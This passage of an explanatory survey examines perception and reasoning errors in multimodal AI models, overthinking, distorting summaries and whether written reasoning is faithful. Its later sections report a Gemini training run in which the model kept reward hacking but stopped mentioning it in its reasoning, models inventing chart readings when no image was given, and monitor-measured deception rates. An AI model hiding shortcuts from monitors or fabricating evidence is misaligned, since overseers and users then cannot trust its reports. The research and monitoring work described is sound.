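The researchers also interrupted the model at commas, full stops and line breaks in its reasoning and told it to answer at once. They called a failure recoverable if the model answered correctly at any of these points. The paper puts recoverable perception errors at 32.35%. This is almost certainly a share of all failures, although the paper's wording suggests a share of perception errors. The introduction says most perception errors are recoverable, which fits 32.35 out of 55.23 (59%) but not 32%.

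Tian's conference slides for *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* support this reading, although their figures differ slightly. In the slides, perception errors make up 57.19% of failures, and the figure for recoverable perception errors is 31.87%. The recoverable figure for each category must be a share of all failures, because these figures add up to 41.86%, Tian's total for recoverable errors.

In the slides, logical errors account for 21.09% of the total, 12 points less than in the paper. Most of the gap comes from how the errors were categorised. A different OpenAI model labelled the errors for the slides, using a fourth category for answers that conflict with the reasoning before them, which accounted for 12.33%. Together, the two categories make up 33.42%, almost exactly the paper's figure for logical errors. The share of perception errors therefore barely changed with the labeller and the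 categories, while the split among the other errors depended heavily on both.

Tian and colleagues conclude from the recoverable cases that the model reasons correctly at first and that long reasoning then leads it astray. Two examples on the slides show how hard this is to establish. In one, the picture contains four white cats. The model answers six without reasoning, four if stopped after describing two of the cats, and five if it finishes. It may have reached the right count and then lost it, but an uncertain count that happened to pass through four could produce the same three answers.

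The other example is more convincing. The question asks for the combined profit of the three most profitable industries in America, which is 20.5. The model answers 24.8 directly and 22.7 after full reasoning, but it answers 20.5 if it has to stop after writing down the figures for one industry. An exact match to one decimal place is unlikely to be luck. The model probably read the other figures from the chart without writing them down, then copied some of them incorrectly when it wrote out its full reasoning.

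Luck could still explain many of the recoverable cases, because the model gets several attempts and needs only one success. On a question with four options, three independent random guesses have a 58% chance ($1 - 0.75^3$) of including the right answer, which is about the share of perception errors that were recoverable. The real attempts share most of their text and are far from independent, so this calculation doesn't show that the result was due to luck. Tian and colleagues call the recoverable share a "loose metric".

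A fixed stopping point avoids the problem because every question then gets one attempt. Measured this way, accuracy on MMStar and HallusionBench peaked partway through the reasoning and had fallen by a little over 2 percentage points by the end, a much smaller loss than the recoverable share suggests.

### Answers that were right and then went wrong

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tracked five open multimodal reasoning models step by step on six benchmarks. They split each chain of thought at its line breaks and, after every step, forced the model to answer by adding a sentence in which it announces that it has suddenly found the answer. They classed a case as *harmful* overthinking if the model was right at some step but wrong at the end, and as *verbose* overthinking if it was right early and just kept writing.

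VL-Rethinker, one of the five models, had the right answer at some step on 84.9% of the questions in MathVista but finished with it on 73.0%. It therefore reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one on 11.9% of the questions. This share ranged from 3.9% to 7.8% across the five models on AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams, and averaged 10.1% over all models and benchmarks.

These figures also count a model as knowing an answer if it reached it once by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, where a guess is often right. They found harmful overthinking less often there, in about 11% of the multiple-choice questions that the models solved at some step, compared with 24% of the free-form ones. This is a good argument, but free-form questions may also be harder and lead to longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances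 to change its answer.

Once a model had reached the right answer, the probability that it was still right fell to about 0.2 after roughly 100 further steps. This matters less in ordinary use, because the average chain had only 17 steps and the few that ran past 100 were presumably for questions that were hard for the model.

A deployed system cannot stop at the first right answer because it has no way to identify it. One alternative is to stop once the answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. In tests, this lowered accuracy from 66.5% without early stopping to 64.3% with a wait of five steps and 63.2% with a wait of two, so some of the later steps were evidently correcting errors.

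The paper also reports that early stopping raised harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step wait, and to 14.1% with the two-step wait. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, under which accuracy plus harmful overthinking should equal the share of questions on which the model was right at some step. Cutting a chain short can't add correct steps, yet the sum rises from 76.6% to 82.7% with the five-step wait. The reported loss of accuracy is more reliable than the reported rise in harmful overthinking.

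Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compared the last correct point with the finished chain in 4,842 harmful cases, where a right answer had become wrong. It labelled the main error in between as a visual, logical or calculation error. The table shows the lowest and highest share of each error type among the five models.

| Benchmark | Visual | Logical | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 45–65% | 36–54% | 0–2% |
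| MMStar (visual detail) | 47–64% | 33–46% | 3–10% |
| VMCBench (mixed multiple choice) | 45–50% | 33–48% | 5–17% |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 37–74% | 21–54% | 5–14% |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 33–59% | 34–48% | 7–19% |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 18–38% | 49–71% | 11–21% |

Calculation slips were not the largest group of errors for any model on any benchmark. In one of the visual cases, a model correctly counted six missing bricks. It then wrongly wrote that two bricks were missing on the right-hand side, added its new figures correctly and answered five. This follows the pattern of the vial example, except that the misreading came after the right answer. In one of the logical cases, a model worked out from a food web that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared. It then answered "herring", although by its own explanation the herring would increase.

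Comparing two points in one chain shows more precisely where the error entered than labelling the whole chain at once. But the model gave the right answer at the earlier point only because the researchers forced it to answer. In an ordinary run, it might not have settled on an answer by then.

This kind of instability also occurs without images. In a text-only test, Qwen3 reached the right answer at some step on 77.9% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but finished with it on 55.8%. A model working with images can also lose a right answer by looking again and seeing something that isn't there.

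### The step where the chain first fails

Most labels identify the kind of error but not its position. *PerceptionComp* (2026), a benchmark of 1,114 five-choice questions about 279 videos, makes it possible to locate the first wrong step. People wrote every question as a set of conditions, each of which requires finding something in the video. In some questions all the conditions describe one target, while in others each condition depends on the result of the one before. For example, the model may have to identify an object, follow it to a later scene and then say what is beside it.

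One study compared failed answers from Google's Gemini 3 models with an expert's solution, condition by condition, and recorded where each chain of reasoning first went wrong.

| First wrong step | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 25% |
| Later | 10% |

If every step carried the same risk, the first error would fall most often at step 1, because every chain reaches that step and some have already failed by step 2. The rise from 5% to 40% is therefore evidence against a constant error rate, as were the results from the list-reordering puzzles. Later conditions may be harder, or the model may track an object less reliably as the chain grows. Models may also recover more often from early errors, and those chains would be missing from the sample because they end in right answers. The decline after step 3 means little, since few of the failing chains were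 still correct by then and shorter questions have no fourth condition.

Experts attributed 60% of the mid-chain failures to spatial conditions. Typically, the model chose an object that matched the description in the question but was in the wrong place. It then reasoned coherently about that object for the rest of the chain, as in the vial example.

More reasoning helped on this benchmark, which seems to contradict the findings on overthinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate with each increase in its thinking limit, from 1,024 tokens up to 8,192, probably because the questions can't be answered from a first impression. People who could watch each video only once scored 18.97%, about the same as guessing, while experts who could rewatch it freely scored 100%. Extra reasoning helps more when the model still has evidence to gather, and mainly adds chances for error when the model can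 answer immediately.

Some apparent misreadings may also result from missing input. OpenAI's o3 received each video as a set of still frames, and its accuracy rose from 34.0% with 16 frames to 43.54% with 50. If the decisive moment falls between two frames, the model has to guess what happened, and its written reasoning may look the same as if it had received a frame showing that moment and misread it.

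### When training targets the misreadings

The errors discussed so far come mostly from small models and were labelled by other models. Wang and colleagues had people label errors from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, using 20 randomly chosen wrong answers from each benchmark. Perception errors were again the most common, followed by reasoning errors, so the pattern is not limited to small models or to AI labellers.

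They then trained the model on additional questions in which almost every step requires a fresh look at the picture and depends on the step before. Its scores improved on 20 of 24 benchmarks. The mix of errors among the corrected answers closely resembled the mix before training, which suggests that better perception was not the whole explanation. If it had been, the training should have corrected mainly answers with perception errors.

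A comparison on a smaller Qwen3.5 model suggests that the links between the steps also matter. The model averaged 70.4 on five benchmarks after training on the full chained questions, in which it had to use one reading to find the next. The average was 66.7 when the chains were cut in half and 64.3 when each question needed only one step.

*ThinkWise* describes a different training method, which rewards long reasoning only if the model pays enough attention to the image. Among 200 labelled failures per model, the share of perception errors was 8.4 percentage points lower with the new method, and the share of "ineffective deep reasoning", meaning long reasoning that has drifted away from the image, was 6.1 points lower. The shares of reasoning and calculation errors were 5.9 and 8.5 points higher.

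The samples are too small for these changes to be strong evidence. For a category that makes up a quarter of each sample of 200, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 8 points.

The researchers deny that the model became worse at calculating, pointing out that removing perception errors raises the share of every other kind. Whether this explains the whole rise depends on which model is the baseline. On the four benchmarks that supplied the failures, the 7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 66% of questions wrongly before any of this training, 35% after standard reinforcement learning and 31% with the new method. Errors more than halved relative to the untrained model, so an unchanged number of calculation errors would have more than doubled their share. Errors fell by only about a tenth relative to the model with standard training, so an 8.5-point rise would almost certainly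 mean that the new method led to more calculation errors.

### What the labels can establish

A model can label thousands of failures with one set of definitions, which would be impractical for people. Comparisons between benchmarks or between models are then reasonably informative, because any bias in the labeller affects both sides to some extent, but absolute shares such as 55% are much less reliable.

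Even people often find it hard to tell perception errors from reasoning errors. In one example from Wang and colleagues, three pictures show a car reversing into a parking space, but the model concludes that the car is leaving. The annotators called this a reasoning error because they judged that the model had read the car's positions correctly. But the model had also described the wheels in the middle picture as angling outward, which another annotator could fairly call a misreading of the manoeuvre, and therefore a perception error.

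A labelling model may also misread the picture. GPT-5 labelled failures from four benchmarks, including MathVerse and LogicVista, on which it scored 81.2% and 70.0% according to the figures Tian and colleagues list for comparison. Having the right answer would help it detect that a chain had failed, but it must still read the chart or diagram correctly to find the faulty step. If it makes the same misreading as the model under study, it will accept that step and look for the error later in the chain. This common-cause failure in the measurement would make perception errors look rarer than they are.

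Labelling only the failures leaves out another necessary figure, which is how often a misreading occurs in answers that turn out right. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them wrong, with misreadings in 276 of the wrong answers, or about 55%. The importance of those misreadings depends on the other 500 answers:

| Misreadings among the 500 right answers | Error rate with a misreading | Error rate without one |
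|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 73% | 36% |
| 276 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, misreadings have no connection with wrong answers, yet a study of the failures would still report that 55% of them contained a misreading. A complete lack of connection is very unlikely, since a misread number usually does affect the answer. But none of these studies gives the figure needed to tell how strong the connection is.

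Even a correct label doesn't prove that the error caused the wrong answer, because the model might have failed anyway at a later step. A direct test would be to correct the labelled step, let the model continue from there and see whether the answer changes.

### Summaries that change an investment decision

Researchers have run a test of this kind on a task that companies already give to AI systems. One model condenses a long source, and a second model decides from the condensed version without seeing the original. The test used only text, but this arrangement is also common in multimodal systems.

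In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge a company differently when they read a summary instead of the original document. They used 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large American companies and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to a list of points about 4% of its original length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then read each original three times and each summary three times, and judged the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish. The researchers averaged each model's probabilities across the three readings and counted a *flip* if the most probable verdict differed between the original and the summary.

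Models don't always give the same verdict twice, so some verdicts would flip even without a summary. The researchers measured how often this happens by having the models read the original again.

| What the deciding model read | Flips on filings | Flips on calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary made with instructions to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
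| The better supported of two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Plain summaries changed the verdict more than four times as often as rereading did. For the last row, an AI agent looked up the points on which two summaries disagreed and chose the one that the original supported better. This worked better than a plain summary, but its small advantage over a single careful summary was not statistically significant. With more points allowed, up to 40, the verdict still changed much more often than with rereading.

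The summaries could have this effect without containing anything false. Lee and colleagues broke the filings into single facts and separated the headline results from the context needed to interpret them, such as a caveat, an offsetting loss or a comparison with expectations. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. If a summary reports a rise in revenue but omits the one-off sale behind it, each sentence is still accurate, so checking them one by one against the source would find no error.

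To test whether the omissions had caused the flips, they put the missing context back into the summaries that had changed a verdict and had the model decide again. For filings, this restored the original verdict in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of routine or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16% to 19%, so roughly half of the recovery came from the context itself and the rest from adding text or from chance. For calls, the figures were 33% with the missing context and 19% to 27% with the other facts. Missing context is therefore one cause of the flips, at least for filings, but much of the effect has another source.

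The choice of summarising model is one possible source of error. Across four summarisers, any two led to different verdicts on about a quarter of the documents. Some made the verdicts more bearish and others more bullish, so a system that always uses the same summariser may be consistently biased in one direction.

A flip isn't necessarily a mistake, since the verdict based on the original may be wrong. To address this, Lee and colleagues used a commercial forecasting product for institutional investors and measured the correlation between its ranking of shares and their actual returns in the next quarter. The correlation was 8.3% higher with the chosen summaries than with the original documents, and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries. These figures imply that plain summaries lowered the correlation by about 12.5% compared with the originals ($1.083/1.238 \approx 0.875$). The test covered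 only three quarters and about a hundred companies, so the gain could easily be larger or smaller in other years.

In the product, the system replaces a plain summary if it leads to a different verdict from the full document, and uses the full document if the disagreement remains. This check requires reading the full document too, which loses some of the saving that summaries were meant to bring.

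An intermediate output can also improve a decision if the source remains in the context. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) measured how far a disclosure in a company's filing moved a model's investment decision on a numerical scale. The model first answered a specific question about the disclosure, then made its decision with both its answer and the filing in its context. The effect was 0.113 when the model's answer was added to a 2,000-token context, and it had the expected sign for all 12 companies. It was only 0.016 when a word-for-word copy of the passage was added instead. In a 128,000-token context, the two figures were 0.055 and 0.018. Letting the model reason for longer did not increase its use of the disclosure.

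The model's restatement of a fact therefore influenced the decision more than the original wording, although both were available. This is useful when the restatement is right, but a wrong one will probably have the same extra influence, and keeping the source in the context may not be enough to correct it. The false descriptions of pictures had a similar effect, with most of the models following the text even though the picture was still there.

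### A game-playing agent and its notes

Over a task lasting hours, a system can write many such restatements and keep reading them back. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plays the video game Pokémon and tracks its progress with stored summaries and goals. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini checks the agent's work for hallucinations.

If the agent writes a false statement into its summary just after a check, it can act on that statement for up to 25 turns before the next check. A goal based on the statement may remain after the statement is corrected, unless the check also covers goals. The second instance doesn't have to continue the agent's line of thought, but it needs the game screen or some other independent record to avoid a common-cause failure.

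Such errors are easier to catch in a game, where the screen keeps showing new evidence, and a lost hour of play harms nobody. An agent that manages a patient's medication or a company's accounts might go days without receiving any input that contradicts a false note it has written.

### What an incident report would need

Suppose an agent like this one spends 500 turns looking for an item that doesn't exist, and its log contains a false note about the item. The note probably led to the search. But one log doesn't show how many false notes the agent wrote in other runs without causing problems, so it can't be used to estimate how often false notes cause failures. People also tend to publish the striking failures, so even a large collection of them would be little help in estimating how common they are.

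The log has no comparison group either. Agents with accurate notes also get stuck, and if they lose 400 turns at the same point in the game, the false note added at most about 100. Replaying the game several times from the same saved position, with the false note and with a corrected one, would provide a comparison and come close to proving the cause, as in the planted-error experiments. A hospital or bank can't be reset to an earlier state, so the developer would have to keep the inputs, the notes and the model version and rerun the decision without affecting real patients or customers.

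Several repetitions are necessary because a single changed outcome may be due to noise. Summaries demonstrably do harm in the study of company filings. But if rereading adds the same amount of noise with or without a summary, about 22% of the verdicts that changed after a plain summary ($7.0/31.5$) would have changed anyway, and an investigator who blamed the summary for one of the changed verdicts would be wrong that often.

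## Studies of whether the visible reasoning explains the answer

When a system fails, its written reasoning is often the only account of how it reached the answer. The value of that account depends on whether each step is true of the input, whether the answer depended on the step, and whether a reader could tell if either is the case. Research on "faithful" reasoning often conflates these questions, although a step can satisfy one and fail the others.

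### Four accounts of one label

The label in the vial example gives a concentration of 2.5 mg/mL, so a 50 mg dose needs 20 mL. The table compares the original reply with three hypothetical ones.

| Written reasoning | Answer | What really produced the answer | Is the reading true? | Did the answer depend on it? | Could a reader of the text tell that something is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
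| Reads 25, calculates 2 mL | 2 mL | The written calculation | No | Yes | No |
| Reads 2.5, calculates 20 mL | 20 mL | An old note with the usual volume | Yes | No | No |
| Reads 2.5, calculates 20 mL | 2 mL | An old note with a wrong volume | Yes | No | Yes, because the answer contradicts the steps |
| Reads 25, calculates 2 mL | 20 mL | A correct look at the photograph | No | No | Yes, but not which of the two is right |

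The original reply is wrong, though only the photograph contradicts it. Its reasoning is still faithful, because the visible calculation produces the answer. If somebody changed "25" to "50" in the first step, the answer would become 1 mL.

The reply that relies on an old note and happens to be right may be more dangerous in the long run. It looks excellent, but the system may still answer 20 mL when the next vial has a different strength.

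Each property needs its own test. Researchers can check whether a step is true by comparing it with the photograph, and whether the answer depends on it by altering the step and letting the system continue. To find out what readers can detect, researchers have to give them faulty reasoning and count the errors they catch. Several studies measure a different property, *consistency*, which means that the reasoning reaches the same conclusion as the answer. Reasoning can be consistent even if it misreads a label or includes a calculation that doesn't affect the answer.

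### False captions and false beginnings

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave models simple questions about pictures, along with one false statement. For example, a question about the number of chairs might come with a caption stating one of the wrong answer options. In another version, the false statement appeared at the start of the model's own reasoning, which the model had to continue.

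The Apple researchers tested five open models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. Accuracy fell substantially with false captions and with false beginnings. The models were misled rather than undecided, since they chose "I'm not sure", when it was an option, on only 0.3% to 9.9% of the questions with false captions, on average.

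For two of the models, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, a false beginning reduced the probability of the correct option to close to zero. Adding a few words of doubt, such as "But I think", restored much of that probability, so the models could evidently still read the picture.

On unaltered questions, the same models hardly needed their reasoning. When the researchers replaced it with a single empty remark, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 percentage points in 23 of 25 comparisons, and the two larger changes were improvements. Like the helper images, written reasoning can therefore do harm when it is wrong, even if it otherwise adds little.

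Qwen3-32B, a text model that could not see the pictures, then judged whether each chain of thought reached the same conclusion as the answer. Two other models gave the same verdict as Qwen3-32B in 89% to 94% of cases. Zhao and colleagues call matching responses faithful, but strictly speaking, the test measured whether the reasoning was consistent with the answer.

When models had to continue from a false statement, many of their correct answers contradicted their own reasoning. SpaceR, for example, was given the false claim that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture. It reasoned that they were at the top, then correctly answered "bottom right". The models that kept their accuracy best were also those whose answers matched their reasoning least often, even on unaltered questions. Their accuracy probably held up because their answers did not follow the written reasoning, which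 would mean that the reasoning explained very little about the answers.

Three closed models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost less accuracy and were much more consistent. In one case, the picture showed four bananas, but according to the caption there were none. Gemini counted four, noted the contradiction, treated the caption as a premise and answered zero. The answer is wrong, but a reader can see from the reasoning exactly how Gemini reached it. Other reasoning from Gemini was less trustworthy, listing web addresses for enlarged crops of a picture when no such crops existed.

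The gap between open and closed models is probably real, but the two groups were tested differently. The researchers could insert a false beginning into an open model's reasoning, but could only instruct a closed model to start from it. The closed models also wrote their reasoning on request, as part of their replies, and may already have reached an answer in hidden reasoning.

### Training that rewards only the answer

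To see how reasoning and answers come to disagree, Zhao and colleagues trained the Qwen model and tested it at intervals. A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, and the right format alone earned 0.1. As training went on, accuracy rose, but consistency between the reasoning and the answer generally fell, even on questions without false statements. This decline is unsurprising, since the reward placed no constraint on what the reasoning said. Results varied a great deal between repeated runs, sometimes more than between different sets of training data, so the general decline is more reliable than any ranking of the data sets.

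The researchers then added true and false captions and beginnings to the training questions. Accuracy with false captions came close to normal, but false beginnings remained more misleading, and consistency still declined.

They also tried rewarding a correct answer only if the reasoning agreed with it. This kept the reasoning and answer aligned but made the model more likely to follow misleading text. When they combined this reward with the added captions, training often collapsed, because copying a true caption was an easy way to be both correct and consistent. One resulting model was given a picture of carrot sticks with a caption that called them celery sticks. Its reasoning only repeated the caption, and it gave the consistent but wrong answer "celery sticks".

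### Wrong words and wrong crops

Some models also enlarge parts of the picture as they reason, and a reviewer may take these crops as proof that the model looked in the right place. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether the answers depend on them. They used two open models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which request crops with a zoom tool, and they altered one kind of step at a time:

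- **Text altered:** GPT-4o inserted mistakes into the written steps with small changes of wording, and the crops stayed the same.
- **Crop altered:** a crop from elsewhere in the picture, with almost no overlap, replaced the original crop, and the text stayed the same.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. VSTAR is the small-object benchmark on which generated helper images lowered accuracy the most, and HR-Bench uses very high-resolution pictures. The last two rows are for a model the researchers trained to use its crops better.

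| Model | Altered step | VSTAR | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Text | −13.09 | −13.25 | −9.00 |
| DeepEyes | Crop | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Text | −8.20 | −4.51 | −3.16 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Crop | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |
| New training | Text | −17.80 | −17.80 | −16.88 |
| New training | Crop | −3.66 | −0.63 | −1.66 |

On VSTAR, wrong text reduced DeepEyes's correct answers by a net 25 out of 191, and wrong crops reduced them by two. None of the crop effects for the two existing models was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models largely ignore their visual evidence.

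The experiment alone may not show this. The full picture stays in the context, so a model that can already get the answer from it loses nothing from a bad crop. The two alterations also differ in strength, because a mistake in the text can assert something false, while a crop of the wrong place is usually just irrelevant.

A more serious problem arises if the fixed text includes what the model wrote after looking at the crop. Suppose a model zooms in on the vial, writes "The label reads 2.5 mg/mL" and calculates from that. Swapping the crop afterwards would not change the answer, even though the reading came from the crop. The experiment would detect only the crop's influence on the answer that doesn't pass through the text. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure, because many answers can change while the number correct hardly does, as happened with the corrupted pictures in *See2Think*.

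A second test supports the conclusion better. GPT-4o judged whether the crops supported the model's answer, then answered the question from the crops alone. On VSTAR, it judged that the crops supported the answer in 50% of DeepEyes's responses and 26% of Pixel-Reasoner's. It answered correctly from the crops in 59% and 41% of cases, respectively. Many of the crops therefore could not have justified the answer. On questions about spatial relations, only 10% of DeepEyes's crops supported its answer, perhaps because a tight crop around one object leaves out the other.

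*Visual Thoughts* (2025), which is more favourable to image steps, compares models that keep the images in their reasoning with models that have them removed or replaced by written descriptions. The images were more useful than the descriptions, especially on hard problems, where the improvement reached 47.83% on one task. Models may well rely on image steps only when the original picture is not enough to solve the problem.

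Liu and colleagues attribute the poor crops to training that rewarded models for using the zoom tool regardless of what it showed. Their own training adds a reward only if a separate model can answer from the crops alone, and the reward is larger for smaller crops. When they removed the preference for small crops, the model learned to select nearly the whole picture. Training with the full reward raised the share of VSTAR responses with sufficient crops to 76%.

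The new model depended somewhat more on its crops, but it also became much more sensitive to wrong text. Mistakes in the written steps lowered its VSTAR accuracy by 17.8 points, more than twice the loss for Pixel-Reasoner, the main baseline. When reasoning is more faithful, the answer depends more on the visible steps, so they explain it better, but an error in them is also more likely to make the answer wrong.

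### Answering without the picture

A simpler test is to ask about a chart without providing it, so that any reading of the chart is invented. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such a test, using questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, with every image removed. OpenAI classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of GPT-5's in thinking mode.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing content, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The low rate shows that training can greatly reduce this behaviour in similar situations. It is weaker evidence that training helps with less obvious gaps, such as a picture too blurred to read.

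The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, gives results for two newer models. It separates questions with strict output rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer, from questions with lenient rules.

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

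OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized the output rules over admitting that the image was missing. This accounts for part of the problem, since a model allowed to output only an integer cannot report a missing chart without breaking the rules. But GPT-5.2 was still 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 with lenient rules. The 9% and the 34% may not be directly comparable, because the earlier document counts responses classed as deceptive, while the later one counts any attempt to answer. All these models are now old, but the reversal shows that a newer model may not keep its predecessor's good behaviour.

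Images can realistically go missing in long tasks, where an application may delete old ones to save space. Anyone watching the exchange can see that no chart is attached, but someone who later reads only the saved text may assume the model had one, and a confident description of the chart would support that assumption.

### Finding the one error in a chain

The *MMErroR* benchmark tests whether a model can diagnose faulty reasoning when given both the text and the picture. GPT-5 inserted a single error into each chain of reasoning and kept the other steps coherent, as in the vial example. Experts checked 10,000 of these chains and kept 1,997. The tested model must classify the error as one of four types: a misread picture, misapplied knowledge, a misunderstood question or faulty logic. In a harder version, it must first decide whether there is an error.

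| Who or what classified the errors | Told that there is an error | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.65% | 61.39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.30% | 58.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.04% | 55.18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.19% | 51.63% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 59.29% | 50.43% |
| Human experts | 76.22% to 89.52% | Not reported |

*MMErroR* gives random choice, which scores about 23%, as a baseline. Always answering "misapplied knowledge" would be a more demanding baseline. It would score 44%, the share of errors in that category. Three of the twelve models scored below 44%, and the best scored less than 23 points above it.

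The drop of 5 to 9 points in the harder version is a rough measure of false acceptance. In those cases, the model could name the type of error when told that one existed, but otherwise accepted the chain or gave a different diagnosis. The benchmark contains no error-free chains, so it cannot measure false alarms, and a checker that flagged every chain as wrong would not be penalized. Models also do not have to locate the error, so one could correctly guess "misread picture" without noticing which part was misread.

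Errors in ordinary reasoning are probably harder to classify than the ones the experts kept, because the experts discarded ambiguous cases and chains with more than one plausible diagnosis. This is another reason to distrust exact percentages of perception and reasoning errors when an AI model labeled the errors.

The researchers also had the models answer the original questions. Models did much better on a question when they had correctly diagnosed its faulty reasoning chain than when they had misdiagnosed it. Models therefore tend to miss errors on questions they would struggle to answer themselves, which is also where their own reasoning most needs checking.

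### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Training can make reasoning that starts out informative less so. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the LessWrong forum, quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

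If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the figures translate as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, and the problem grew by a quarter overall. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half.

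A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, but only the second keeps the shortcut's reward. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that set the rewards, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

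A similar mistake could plausibly hide a model's uncertainty about images. If a developer penalised remarks such as "the second digit is blurred", the model might learn to read more carefully, or it might just stop mentioning the blur. This is an analogy, because the Google results concern shortcuts, not misread images.

### Reasoning in vectors

A person can read a chain of thought because the model turns its internal state, a vector, into a token at every step. This discards most of the information in the vector.

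Some newer models skip this conversion for part of their reasoning. Zhao and colleagues mention work on "continuous visual tokens", which are vectors that a model produces and reads back without turning them into words or a picture. They are appealing because they can represent shapes or positions that would be hard to put into words. In the vial example, however, thousands of numbers might replace the step "The label gives a concentration of 25 mg/mL". A reviewer could not compare these numbers with the photograph, and could see the error only in a later written step or in the answer.

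Inspection is still possible, but it requires access to the model's internals:

- **Decoding:** a second network translates the vectors into a picture or a sentence. It may add plausible detail of its own, as image generators do, so a clear "2.5" in the translation would not prove that the vectors contained a decimal point.
- **Probing:** a small classifier learns to predict one property from the vectors, such as whether the label has a decimal point. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.
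- **Swapping:** the researcher replaces the vectors with those from a photograph of a 5 mg/mL vial. If the answer changes to 10 mL, it depended on the vectors, although nobody has read them.

*MMErroR* applies a *logit lens* to Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that reasons in words. The lens takes a vector from inside the model and finds the words the model would produce if it had to write at that point. When the model correctly diagnosed one misreading, the words "darkest cone" matched the part of the image that showed the cone. In a case it failed to diagnose, the words and the image no longer matched. Two cases are too few to establish how reliably the method would predict failure.

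Readable reasoning may also leave out much of what determines the answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning may make their real decisions largely in internal vectors, while training shapes the text toward whatever earns the reward. If so, the same internal tests are useful for models that appear to explain their answers, and readable and unreadable reasoning differ only in degree.

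### A safety asset and a source of false confidence

The best argument for keeping reasoning readable is that people and programs already find problems in it. Using monitors that read the reasoning in samples of real traffic, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.1 Thinking deceived users 7.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 1.6%. The deception included invented facts, false reports of what a tool had returned, and final answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. Nobody could detect that last kind from the answer alone. Google's run also began with 89% of shortcuts mentioned in the text, a large benefit that a training mistake could remove.

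The monitors can count only cases that are visible in the reasoning, so the true rates may be higher. In particular, a model that misreads a chart and treats the result as correct is not being deceptive, so its reasoning shows no sign of deception.

How much confidence a reviewer should gain from sound-looking reasoning depends on how often wrong answers also come with it. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, and let $s_w$ and $s_r$ be the chances that the reasoning looks sound when the answer is wrong and when it is right. Then

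$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{looks sound}) = \frac{e\,s_w}{e\,s_w + (1-e)\,s_r}$$

Suppose that a reviewer accepts only answers whose reasoning looks sound, that 10% of answers are wrong, and that the reasoning looks sound for 95% of right answers. If all the errors are faulty inferences, and only 30% of those look sound, then 3.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. If all the errors are misreadings, and 95% of those look sound, then 10% of the accepted answers are still wrong.

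With equal numbers of both kinds, 6.8% of the answers that pass are wrong, and about three quarters of those errors are misreadings. The review has removed most of the errors that a reader can find, so a reviewer who judges the system by those errors will think it safer than it is. (The figures are illustrative, but any review of text alone has this bias.)

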